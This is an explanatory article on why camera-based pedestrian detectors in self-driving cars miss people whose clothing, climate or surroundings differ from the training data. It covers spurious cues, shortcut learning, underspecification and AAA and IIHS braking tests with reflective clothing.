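# Why vision systems fail in new climates and cultures: the self-driving car that recognises people by their clothing

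## The clothing example and the terms needed to follow it

Many cars have cameras and software that finds people in the images so the car can brake for them. The software learns to do this from example pictures taken in particular places. When the car drives somewhere with different weather, clothing or street life, it may miss more of the people in front of the car.

The developers of a self-driving car might gather nearly all their pictures in cool cities where almost everyone wears trousers and a jacket. In those pictures, two trouser legs below a torso reliably indicate a person, so the software learns to detect people by them. If the developers then send the car to a hot country, or to a city where many people wear long robes or veils, the software would still detect people in trousers but miss some of the others, whom a human driver would notice.

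This car is hypothetical and does not represent any manufacturer's product. The closest documented case involves clothing colour. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving car safety and mentions an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Koopman's team found the failure by testing. The system had "apparently" had no training in rain or in construction zones, where yellow coats and vests are common, though the team only inferred this cause.

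### From labelled images to braking

The software is a detector, a trained vision model that draws boxes around objects in an image, labels each one (for example "person") and gives each a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. To build a detector, human annotators first draw the correct boxes by hand. Training takes many of these boxes. For example, participants in a recent competition run by the video software company Milestone Systems trained their models on about 13,000 frames containing around 150,000 marked objects.

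The model is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training it processes an image and outputs its boxes, and a formula called the loss expresses the difference between those boxes and the annotators' boxes as a single number. The training procedure shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more images many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what a person looks like, and the loss contains no term for legs or faces, so the model can learn to use any property of the pixels that helps it put the right box in the right place.

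A property that the model uses in this way is called a cue. Body outline, trousers and the pavement behind a person can all be cues. A spurious cue correlates with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. Trousers are a spurious cue for "person", even if they seem a sensible one in Oslo. Training often favours spurious cues because they are easy to learn.

On the road, the network outputs many candidate boxes for every frame, most of them with low scores. The software then merges boxes that cover the same object and discards those that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the box around a woman in a long robe scores 0.45, her box is discarded, and the rest of the car's software gets the same output as it would for an empty road. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps her box, but also keeps every box around a litter bin or shadow that scores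 0.35. Developers cannot keep lowering the threshold, because a car that brakes hard for shadows endangers the traffic behind it.

Cummings (2021) explains in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that once the algorithm has classified an object, it can apply a rule for that kind of object, such as stopping for an animal in the car's path. Between classifying an object and braking, the software typically follows each box over several frames and estimates whether the object's path will cross the car's. If the software misses a person, it has no object to apply the rule to.

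A late detection can be nearly as bad as none. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second. If braking starts half a second after a steady detection and takes another 12 metres, the car stops in about 19 metres. A person standing 25 metres ahead is then safe if the detector finds them immediately, but if their score stays below the threshold for one more second, the car hits them at about 40 km/h.

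### What else might catch the person

How much a missed detection matters depends on who or what else is watching the road. In a car with driver assistance, a human drives and software helps. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision. The driver should see a pedestrian the camera misses, but may not be paying attention. Cummings discusses the deaths of several Tesla drivers using Autopilot, and of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car during human-supervised testing. Cummings argues that in all of these cases inattentive drivers did not realise that the cars still needed their judgement.

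A driverless vehicle has nobody at the wheel to make the correction. Hackaday's *Alfred Jones Talks About the Challenges of Designing Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) describes the highest level of driving automation as a vehicle that drives itself, with no human oversight, in any condition a human driver could manage. Such a vehicle would also have to work in a country new to it. Robotaxis are more limited. Each has an operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, roads, weather, light, speed) in which it is meant to work, and Koopman describes current services as a hybrid in which remote human assistants help with situations the computer cannot handle. But the vehicle has to recognise when it needs help, which Koopman calls a huge technical challenge because machine learning tends to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations. The robed woman who scores 0.45 may well prompt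 no request for help, because the software has detected nothing to ask about.

Other sensors are more promising. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them, though people reflect them less strongly than cars do. Lidar does something similar with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional outline. A thermal camera registers heat, so a warm body stands out on a cold night but much less on a hot afternoon. All three can detect something standing in the road without relying on trousers as a cue. They can also help with the opposite error, detecting a person who isn't there. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* shows camera software mistaking a picture of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. A depth measurement could correct that mistake by showing that the van door is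 flat.

Still, extra sensors do not solve the problem. If a trained model also interprets the lidar outline, and its training data contained few robes, it may label a robed person as something else. The car might then slow for an obstacle but fail to predict that the person is about to step off the kerb.

Outsiders have a hard time telling how well a given car is protected against detection failures because, as Jie Zhang notes, carmakers do not release the details of their pedestrian-detection software. Zhang's team found that open-source detectors did worse on children and on people with darker skin. In King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*, Zhang argues that carmakers probably have the same problem, because they usually build on the same open-source systems. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, objected that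 its vehicles do not rely on camera images alone, according to Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*. Both points are reasonable, so a weakness in a camera-only detector is a reason to test the whole car, but it does not show that the whole car has the same weakness.

### Distribution shift and its three forms

The problem in the clothing example is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test environments. Let x be the image and y the right answer, here "person" or "no person". Then P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is right, and P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the image. A shift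 can involve a change in any of these.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes while the probability of each label for a given image, P(y|x), stays the same. Robes were one outfit in a thousand in the training pictures but are half the outfits in the new city. The correct label for someone in a robe is still "person", but the detector was trained on very few such images.

In label shift, P(y), or how often each class occurs, changes, but the appearance of each class stays the same. For example, a car's detector might be trained on pictures from quiet suburbs, where most stretches of road are empty, and then used in a crowded market district in the same country, where people dress the same way. The detector's scores partly reflect how rare people were in training, so they tend to be too low in the market district, and a threshold that suited the suburbs will discard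 too many real people.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x): the same image now has a different right answer, or the same answer with a different probability. That sounds odd for people, who do not stop being people at a border. It can happen when the image contains little information. A dark upright shape twenty pixels high, far down the road, was nearly always a bollard or a folded parasol in the training city. In the new city the same twenty pixels are often a woman in a black robe. (Usage varies here. *Distributional shift*, an online reference text, keeps that term for changes in the inputs and treats concept shift as a separate thing.)

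The clothing example is mainly a covariate shift, complicated by a spurious cue. P(y|x) has hardly changed when x is the whole image, but it has changed a great deal when x is the cue alone. Suppose that 2 of every 100 upright shapes without trousers were people in the training city, and that 30 are in the new city. A model that uses the full outline of the body can cope with this. But a model that has effectively reduced the image to "trousers or no trousers" will classify every shape without trousers as not a person, which was right 98 times in 100 in the training city and is right 70 times in the new one.

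Real moves between places mix all three forms. An "edge case" can involve any of them, since Koopman's working definition for a vehicle covers anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. The examples include heavy parkas in summer and shorts in winter. By this definition, a robe can be an edge case in a city where a million people wear one.

### Counting misses, and what "brittle" means

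Testers measure a detector by running it on images in which annotators have already drawn boxes around the people. A person counts as found if one of the detector's "person" boxes overlaps the annotator's box closely enough. Recall is the share of real people the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it fails to find. A false alarm is a "person" box with no person in it. Engineers also call misses false negatives and false alarms false positives, and ERCIM News' *Cultural Contexts in AI Design* lists both among the measures for safety-critical functions such as pedestrian detection. Recall depends on the threshold, since lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms.

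A detector's overall recall can hide poor performance on a small subgroup (a part of the test data defined by one property, such as wearing a robe). Suppose a detector finds 95% of people in trousers and 60% of people in robes. In a city where 2% of people wear robes and the rest wear trousers, its recall is 94.3%. In a city where half wear robes, the same detector's recall is 77.5%, and its miss rate is 22.5% instead of 5.7%, roughly four times as high. The detector was just as poor at finding people in robes in the first city, but there were too few of them to lower the overall figure much.

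Engineers often call such systems brittle. Cummings uses the term to mean that an algorithm cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) disputes both parts of the usual meaning, that a component works very well within some bounds and that it breaks readily beyond them. It argues that the most celebrated AI systems fail orders of magnitude more often than safety-critical work allows, even on familiar data. It also argues that performance declines smoothly as the data move away from the training conditions, sometimes at a rate comparable to humans'.

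The second objection fits the clothing example fairly well. A long coat hides part of the legs, a knee-length tunic hides more, and a full robe hides all of them, so the scores would probably fall gradually. For each person, the threshold turns that gradual fall into an abrupt switch from found to missed. Across a whole city, the system would miss a few more people per hundred, which is much harder to notice than a breakdown.

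### Armstrong's question

Writers on AI safety use cases like this one to ask how a concept learned in one setting should extend to another. Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, has worked on this question for years. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, starts from the observation that most human concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. Death once meant that the heart had stopped, and this definition worked until surgeons could stop a heart and restart it. The primer calls such a breakdown model splintering. Concept extrapolation repairs it by extending the old concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

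On this view, the detector's concept of "person" splinters when bodies no longer come with trousers, while the human concept stays intact. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong places such cases on a continuum. At one end is the question of whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, which has one trivial answer. At the other end are changes in our whole picture of the world, where it may be unclear even to people what an old concept should become. The robed pedestrian belongs with the painted car, so it clearly illustrates a machine missing an obvious extension of a concept. It is a poor guide to the other end of the continuum, which worries Armstrong most.

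Armstrong and colleagues tested a remedy in CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, an ordinary trained agent kept going right and picked the coin up in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 56% for a policy of always going right. Their system used the new levels, without reward information, to produce both candidate goals. A human then picked the correct one, and after further training the success rate rose to 72%.

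A street scene contains far more than two features that a classifier could use. Armstrong remarks in the interview that even a picture of two handwritten digits, one above the other, contains hundreds, and that new, unlabelled data show which of them do not always occur together. For the car, those data would be ordinary street footage from the new city, showing people whose trousers are not visible.

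## How a detector comes to rely on clothing

A detector can come to depend on trousers without any programming mistake. Training reinforces whatever lowers the average error, and in the hypothetical car's training city, relying on trousers lowers it a great deal, even though wearing them is a local custom. The developers then test the detector on held-back images from the same streets, where trousers are just as useful a cue, so the dependence raises the test score.

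### Two cues and their weights

Suppose a detector uses two cues to judge whether a candidate box contains a person. It detects a human body shape in 90% of people and 10% of other objects, because parked cars hide some people and some signposts have a roughly human outline. It detects familiar clothing, meaning the trousers and jackets worn in the training city, in 98% of people and 2% of other objects. Half of the candidate boxes contain people. Among people, and among other objects, the two cues are independent, so the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other.

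Under these assumptions, the best way to combine the cues is to add up their log-odds weights. A cue's weight is the natural logarithm of how many times more often it appears in people than in other objects:

- body shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20
- familiar clothing: ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89

Each cue adds its weight to the score if it is visible and subtracts the same amount if it is missing. The two amounts are equal only because the percentages in this example are symmetrical. A score s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of zero gives a probability of 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector accepts every candidate with a positive score.

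| Body shape visible | Familiar clothing visible | Score | Probability of "person" | Share of people at home | Share of people in the new city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6.09 | 0.998 | 88.2% | 45% |
| no | yes | 1.69 | 0.84 | 9.8% | 5% |
| yes | no | −1.69 | 0.16 | 1.8% | 45% |
| no | no | −6.09 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 5% |

Clothing has the larger weight, so it determines the detector's answer in every case, and body shape affects only the detector's confidence. For example, someone with a clear body shape and unfamiliar clothes scores 2.20 − 3.89 = −1.69, a probability of about 0.16, so the detector does not classify them as a person.

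At home, this detector is right 98% of the time. In a city where only half the people wear familiar clothes, it finds only 50% of the people. A detector that used shape alone would be right only 90% of the time at home, but it would find 90% of the people in the new city.

The estimate of 0.16 is correct in the training city. Out of 1,000 people there, 18 have a visible body shape and unfamiliar clothes. Out of 1,000 other objects, 98 show the same combination. So about 84% of such candidates are signposts or other objects, and the detector is right to give them a low probability of being people. The estimate becomes wrong only when the developers use the detector in a city where these proportions differ.

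Training arrives at these weights because they give the lowest loss that the two cues allow. With the usual logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the average loss at home is 0.33 for shape alone, 0.10 for clothing alone and 0.06 for both together. Once the network uses clothing, adding shape lowers the loss by only 0.04. With this loss, each image changes the network's weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. For a person in trousers, that gap is 0.5 at the start and 0.02 once the network has learned the clothing cue, so the same image then pushes the network towards other cues only about a twenty-fifth as strongly.

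Real detectors combine thousands of cues, many of them correlated, and most of what they process is background rather than people, so the exact figures mean little. Real detectors are more likely to follow the same sequence, in which training gives most of the weight to a very reliable cue and the home test set then shows no harm from it.

### Shortcuts, and why the usual test misses them

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling their footage and holding some of it back. In the example, 98% of the people in both the training and test sets would therefore wear familiar clothes. Anyone comparing the two detectors would see scores of 98% and 90% and choose the higher-scoring one, which fails abroad.

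In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut because it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. As an example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than random guessing.

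The network had learned positions. At least three rules fitted its training images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. No test with the same layout could have told those rules apart. (A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this particular shortcut, so the design of the network matters too.)

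Another of their examples is that networks trained on pictures of cows on grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Cows do stand on grass most of the time, just as most people in a cool city wear trousers. Many shortcuts come from ordinary regularities like these, which careful labelling will not remove.

Detectors that draw boxes around objects show the same effect. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment that made a growing share of the trucks in the data white and a growing share of the buses some other colour. The stronger this link between colour and vehicle type, the better the detector scored on test images with the same link. A rising score on a biased test set can therefore mean that the detector is relying more on the bias.

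### Why the easy cue tends to win

In the worked example, the detector relies on clothing because it is a more reliable cue than shape. The detector might also rely on clothing when it is equally reliable or even less so, because neural networks tend to learn simple cues first and sometimes don't go on to learn more complex ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested which of two clues image networks rely on. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to answer. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the vehicle photographs at random, the networks' answers did not change. When they swapped the digits instead, accuracy fell to chance. The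 networks made no use of the vehicles, although a network trained on the vehicle photographs alone reached 95.4%.

A further experiment used artificial data in which one simple cue was 95% reliable and several complex cues were 100% reliable. Networks trained only on the complex cues learned them perfectly. When the simple cue was added, the networks used only that cue, and their accuracy fell to about 95% even on data of the kind they had trained on.

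This evidence is limited. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a "feature". They supplied one and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than any detector in a car. Trousers are plausibly a simpler cue than a body outline, though neither group measured this. Two upright, parallel legs look much alike from one image to the next, while an outline changes whenever someone bends down, turns or pushes a pram.

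### Equal scores at home, different behaviour elsewhere

Now suppose the network could detect body shape as reliably as clothing, each in 98% of people and 2% of other objects. A detector that used only shape and a detector that used only clothing would both score 98% at home. In the new city, the shape detector would find 98% of people and the clothing detector 50%. The home data give the developers no reason to prefer either, and which one they get may depend on the random numbers the network starts from.

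In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test images the copies scored almost the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated ones.

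They found a similar pattern in medicine. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease agreed closely on images from familiar types of camera but diverged on images from a type absent from the training data.

The detector in the original two-cue example fails for a different reason, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. Relying on clothing is the best policy at home, so every well-trained copy would do it and fail in the new city. Retraining with another seed will not fix a structural failure, so the developers need different data or a different objective. If the training is underspecified, some copies may already be good enough, but only a test outside the home conditions can identify them. If a detector passed such a test last year, that is only weak evidence that this year's retrained version would pass, even if both have the same score at home.

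### What large pretrained models change

The networks in the 2020 experiments were small by today's standards. Developers now often start from a pretrained encoder, a network that has learned from millions or billions of web images to turn a picture into a list of numbers that later software can use. They then train a detector on top of it with their own street images. Web images on that scale include people in robes, and recent work suggests that pretraining on them reduces the clothing problem but doesn't eliminate it. The size of the reduction depends mostly on the data.

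*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also corrects part of the older account by Geirhos and colleagues, who held that networks rely strongly on surface texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape. The researchers removed one kind of information at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline. A finer 6 × 6 shuffle, which also breaks up the contours of individual parts, left it with only 28%, while people kept 76%.

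So the older networks recognised objects largely by the shapes of their parts. That fits the clothing example well, since a trouser leg is only part of a human outline. A modern training recipe raised the same network's figure from 28% to 62%, and a newer design, ConvNeXtV2, reached 65%. A detector built in 2026 therefore probably relies less on parts than one built ten years earlier, although these results came from photographs of everyday objects.

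Pretraining can also add shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced which parts of an image made three widely used encoders treat two pictures as similar. For pictures of fish, all three responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. One of them, CLIP, matched two garbage trucks by a text logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every truck picture, so that it no longer helped tell them apart, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they rebalanced the fish pictures so that the presence of people no longer predicted the correct label, accuracy with another encoder, BarlowTwins, fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

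These drops are modest, but every model built on the same encoder can have the same weakness. If an encoder captures little information about fish, a fish classifier built on it has little to rely on except the people holding them.

Some shortcuts are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. In web data, these traces correlate with the subject of the picture. For example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers created 22 compression settings, assigned one to each class of object and varied how often each class's images used its setting. As they strengthened this link, accuracy rose on test images that shared it and fell on the original test images, though weak links caused no noticeable drop.

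That last result is mildly reassuring for cues that correlate only loosely with people, but clothing in a single cool city correlates closely with them. The study also means that a car company that changes camera suppliers when it enters a new country may alter cues that nobody knew the detector was using.

Making the model larger does not reliably help. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 publicly available models that link images and text. One test used composite pictures in which the background and a nearby object could both mislead, such as a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light. The measure was each model's accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst. Two models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, a standard test of general recognition, but 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst subgroups.

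In comparisons where only model size changed, larger models scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst subgroup. The individual results were split almost evenly between gains and losses, which suggests that size makes no dependable difference. Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst subgroup, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues tested no model above 3.6 billion parameters, so the largest current models could behave differently.

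In mid-2025, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns found in real images, and even the best models at the time often relied on them. Those models are no longer the best, and none was a car's pedestrian detector. For the hypothetical car, this work suggests that a pretrained encoder gives the developers a better start, but that training it further on street images full of people in trousers can still reward reliance on clothing.

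### Detectors that equated heat with people

The best-documented parallel in person detection involves body heat. Some detectors combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one so that they work by day and by night. *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in three popular datasets for training these detectors, people were visible to both cameras by day and mainly to the thermal camera at night. No scene showed a person who was clear in the ordinary image but hidden in the thermal one, so every person in the training data was visible to the thermal camera.

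The researchers collected 1,000 pairs of images that broke this rule. In 737 of them, people stood behind glass, which blocks thermal radiation. The other 263 included people in heat-insulating clothes, such as firefighters' protective gear. The researchers measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. Four existing detectors trained on the KAIST dataset scored between 3.64 and 36.95 on these pairs. The detector that did best on KAIST's test images, with an average miss rate of 8.67%, scored 21.69.

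A detector can score poorly on new scenes for many reasons, so low scores alone would not prove that heat was the cause. Stronger evidence comes from a change Kim and colleagues made to the same detector. Their version also produces one score from the ordinary image alone and another from the thermal image alone. If the two agree, the detector combines the cameras as usual. If they disagree, it subtracts the part of the result that comes directly from the thermal image. The modified detector scored 70.44 after training on the same KAIST images, with no hidden-heat examples added. The ordinary images therefore already contained enough information for the higher score, but the original detector had not used it.

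The modified detector did no worse overall on the ordinary KAIST test, where its miss rate was 8.54%, but it did slightly worse at night (5.93% against 5.05%), when heat is most useful. The gains also varied with the training data. With CVC-14, another of the datasets, the score rose only from 13.36 to 34.96. The test was also fairly narrow, as it used eight volunteers and mostly showed people behind windows, who are in no danger from a car. But the firefighters are close to the clothing example, because their clothing removed the cue the detector had learned to expect while leaving them perfectly visible to a human. A thermal camera therefore helps with unfamiliar clothing only if the software that combines the images still works when the heat is missing.

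### A camera that looks for clothing on purpose

A designer can also choose clothing as the cue deliberately. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) describes a small camera built at Fujifilm for jobs such as searching for disaster victims. It looks for clothing because detectors that rely on shape can miss someone who is lying down or half buried when they are trained on COCO, a widely used dataset in which about 85% of the people are upright.

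HitoMi-Cam measures light in four narrow wavelength bands, from blue to the edge of the infrared. Common fibres such as cotton, polyester and wool reflect these bands in characteristic proportions. A tiny neural network labels each pixel as clothing or not, and the software draws a box around each connected patch of clothing, whatever its shape.

In 160 frames simulating a search and rescue scene, HitoMi-Cam reached an average precision of 0.935 (on a scale from 0 to 1), against 0.538 for the best of seven shape-based detectors. In 1,200 frames of ordinary scenes, it scored 0.340, against 0.978 for the best shape-based detector. HitoMi-Cam often found only half of someone's outfit, or merged people standing close together into one box. The rescue test somewhat favoured it, because the "victims" were clothes laid on the ground, with no human shape to find. Ono also chose the reported model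 from 42 training runs. He presents the camera as a complement to shape-based detectors.

The camera responds to the fabric of a garment and not to its cut, so it should detect a cotton robe about as well as cotton trousers. Ono names minimal clothing as a limitation, since the method uses clothing as a proxy for a person. The camera would have little to detect on a hot beach road, and it would raise false alarms throughout a clothes shop. Any single cue, including shape, fails in some places, and Ono could state where this one fails in advance because it was a deliberate choice. The developers of the hypothetical car never chose trousers as a cue, so they would not have a similar list of places where it fails.

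### Is clothing a legitimate cue?

One could object that there is nothing wrong with using clothing to detect people. Nearly everyone on a street wears it, few other things do, and human drivers surely notice a coat before they make out a face. Ignoring such good evidence would make the detector worse.

Clothing is a good cue for a person, and so is heat. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, starts from the observation that an object's surroundings both improve detection and introduce bias. Kim and colleagues found much the same for heat. When they subtracted the direct effect of the thermal image every time, the miss rate on the ordinary KAIST images was 12.10%, compared with 8.54% when they subtracted it only where the cameras disagreed. Geirhos and colleagues say the fault lies in treating one useful attribute as if it defined the object.

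The detector in the two-cue example would make better use of clothing if its developers recalculated the weights for the new city, where half the people wear familiar clothes and 2% of other objects still appear to. Seeing familiar clothing would then add ln(0.50 / 0.02) = 3.22, almost as much as before. Not seeing it would subtract 0.67 (ln(0.50 / 0.98) = −0.67), much less than before. A robed person with a clear body shape would score about 1.5, a probability of 0.82, so the detector would find them.

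With these weights, recall in the new city is 95%, compared with 90% for shape alone. But the detector also wrongly classifies 11.8% of other objects as people, compared with 10% for shape alone and 2% for the original detector.

Motion could also help, if the software compares several frames before it decides. Suppose 70% of people move in a way that only 10% of other objects do. Motion then has a weight of ln(0.70 / 0.10) = 1.95. Even with the original clothing weight, a robed person walking across the road scores 2.20 + 1.95 − 3.89 = 0.26, a probability of 0.56, and is narrowly detected. The same person standing still at the kerb is missed, because the lack of motion lowers their probability to about 0.06. Adding good cues therefore helps only some of the people a detector misses when it gives clothing too much weight.

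Developers who judge by the home test set alone have no reason to reduce that weight, because the original detector scores 98% in the training city and the recalculated two-cue detector would score 94%.

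## Tests of production cars with differently dressed pedestrians

Outsiders cannot inspect the detector in a production car, but they can send a dummy across the car's path, change the dummy's clothes and see whether the car still brakes. Since January 2025, three motoring organisations have published such tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB). All three used reflective clothing, so their results concern road workers and schoolchildren rather than people in robes.

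The testers worked mainly in the dark, where pedestrians most need help and AEB works worst. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that about 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2023 happened at night. Earlier research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, found that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. The institute's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) repeats those findings and describes the first of the clothing tests.

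### Adding reflective strips to the same black clothes

The institute's researchers tested three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy that was crossing its path at a right angle. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and black sweatpants
- the same black clothes with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints
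- a retroreflective jacket with black sweatpants
- a white sweatshirt and white pants

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks very bright to anyone sitting just behind the headlights. The strips followed a pattern like the one on road workers' clothing, although real workwear is usually orange or yellow. The researchers ran the trials with no street lighting, with 10 lux on the crossing and with 20 lux. (Lux measures how much light falls on a surface, and 20 is the US federal recommendation for crossings.)

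The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The table shows the average percentage by which each of these two cars slowed with low beams on.

| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | Black clothes with strips | Reflective jacket | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
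| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

The two black outfits make the most informative comparison because they differ only in the strips. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% when the dummy wore plain black and not at all when the outfit had strips. The CR-V slowed by 39% for plain black and also did not slow for the strips. Both cars could detect the dummy in plain black in time to brake, at least in some runs, and adding the strips prevented this.

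On low beams without street lighting, the CR-V did not slow for any outfit, so those runs provide no evidence about the effect of clothing. The researchers tested high beams only with the plain black clothes and no street lighting. In those runs, the CR-V slowed by 40% and the CX-5 by 68%. Switching to high beams therefore made about as much difference as some of the changes of clothes.

Plain white clothing also changed the outcome, but not always in the same direction. At 10 lux the CR-V did far better with white clothes than with black ones (95% against 9%), while at 20 lux the CX-5 did far worse (32% against 84%). Brighter streets did not always help either, as the CR-V slowed less for the white outfit at 20 lux than at 10.

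These figures are averages, and very different outcomes can produce the same average. A 62% speed reduction could mean that the car lost about 62% of its speed in every run, or that it stopped completely in about six runs out of ten and did not brake at all in the others.

The Forester stopped without touching the dummy in every run except one with the reflective strips at 10 lux, in which it lost 82% of its speed. A car on sale in 2023 could therefore cope with all four outfits at this speed. But because the Forester almost always stopped in time, the test could not have revealed a smaller effect of clothing, such as later braking or a failure at 35 mph.

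The strips help human drivers a great deal. David Kidd, who ran the study, explains that strips on moving joints let drivers quickly recognise the movement as a person's. A detector that works on one frame at a time cannot pick up that movement, and in a single frame the strips are a few bright bars at odd angles.

### The same workwear by day and at night

In 2025, AAA tested four cars with a pedestrian dummy that crossed their path in either its standard, non-reflective clothes or full high-visibility workwear. The workwear was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material that met the strictest US class for such clothing (ANSI Class 3). The cars were a 2024 Honda Accord and three 2025 models: a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3.

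Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy with moving limbs, which a robotic platform carried across the road at walking pace. If the car gave a warning, the test driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second but did not brake or steer. Each car made five runs per outfit by day and five at night, with low beams and no street lighting. The table gives the night-time results.

| Car | Standard clothes: runs with braking | Standard clothes: collisions avoided | Workwear: runs with braking | Workwear: collisions avoided |
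|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Workwear made almost no difference to the combined result for the four cars, which avoided 12 of 20 collisions when the dummy wore standard clothes and 13 of 20 when it wore workwear. But the Accord gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed in all five workwear runs. The risk to a road worker depends on which car is approaching, and the combined result doesn't show how much that risk differs between models.

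Five runs per outfit is a small number, however. The Accord braked in three of its ten night runs, all with standard clothes. If clothing made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in twelve, and a result as favourable to workwear as the Malibu's about one time in four. The testers also finished the runs in standard clothes before starting those in workwear, so anything that changed during the evening, such as the fading twilight, could have contributed.

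An earlier test makes the Accord's result easier to believe. In that test another Honda, the CR-V, braked for a pedestrian in plain black clothes under street lights but never for one wearing reflective strips. The Malibu's improvement isn't supported by a similar result from another test.

In daylight, the Accord, the Camry and the Malibu avoided every collision, whichever outfit the dummy wore. The Accord kept slightly more distance from the dummy in workwear, 2.81 to 3.07 metres, compared with 2.41 to 2.94 metres in the other outfit.

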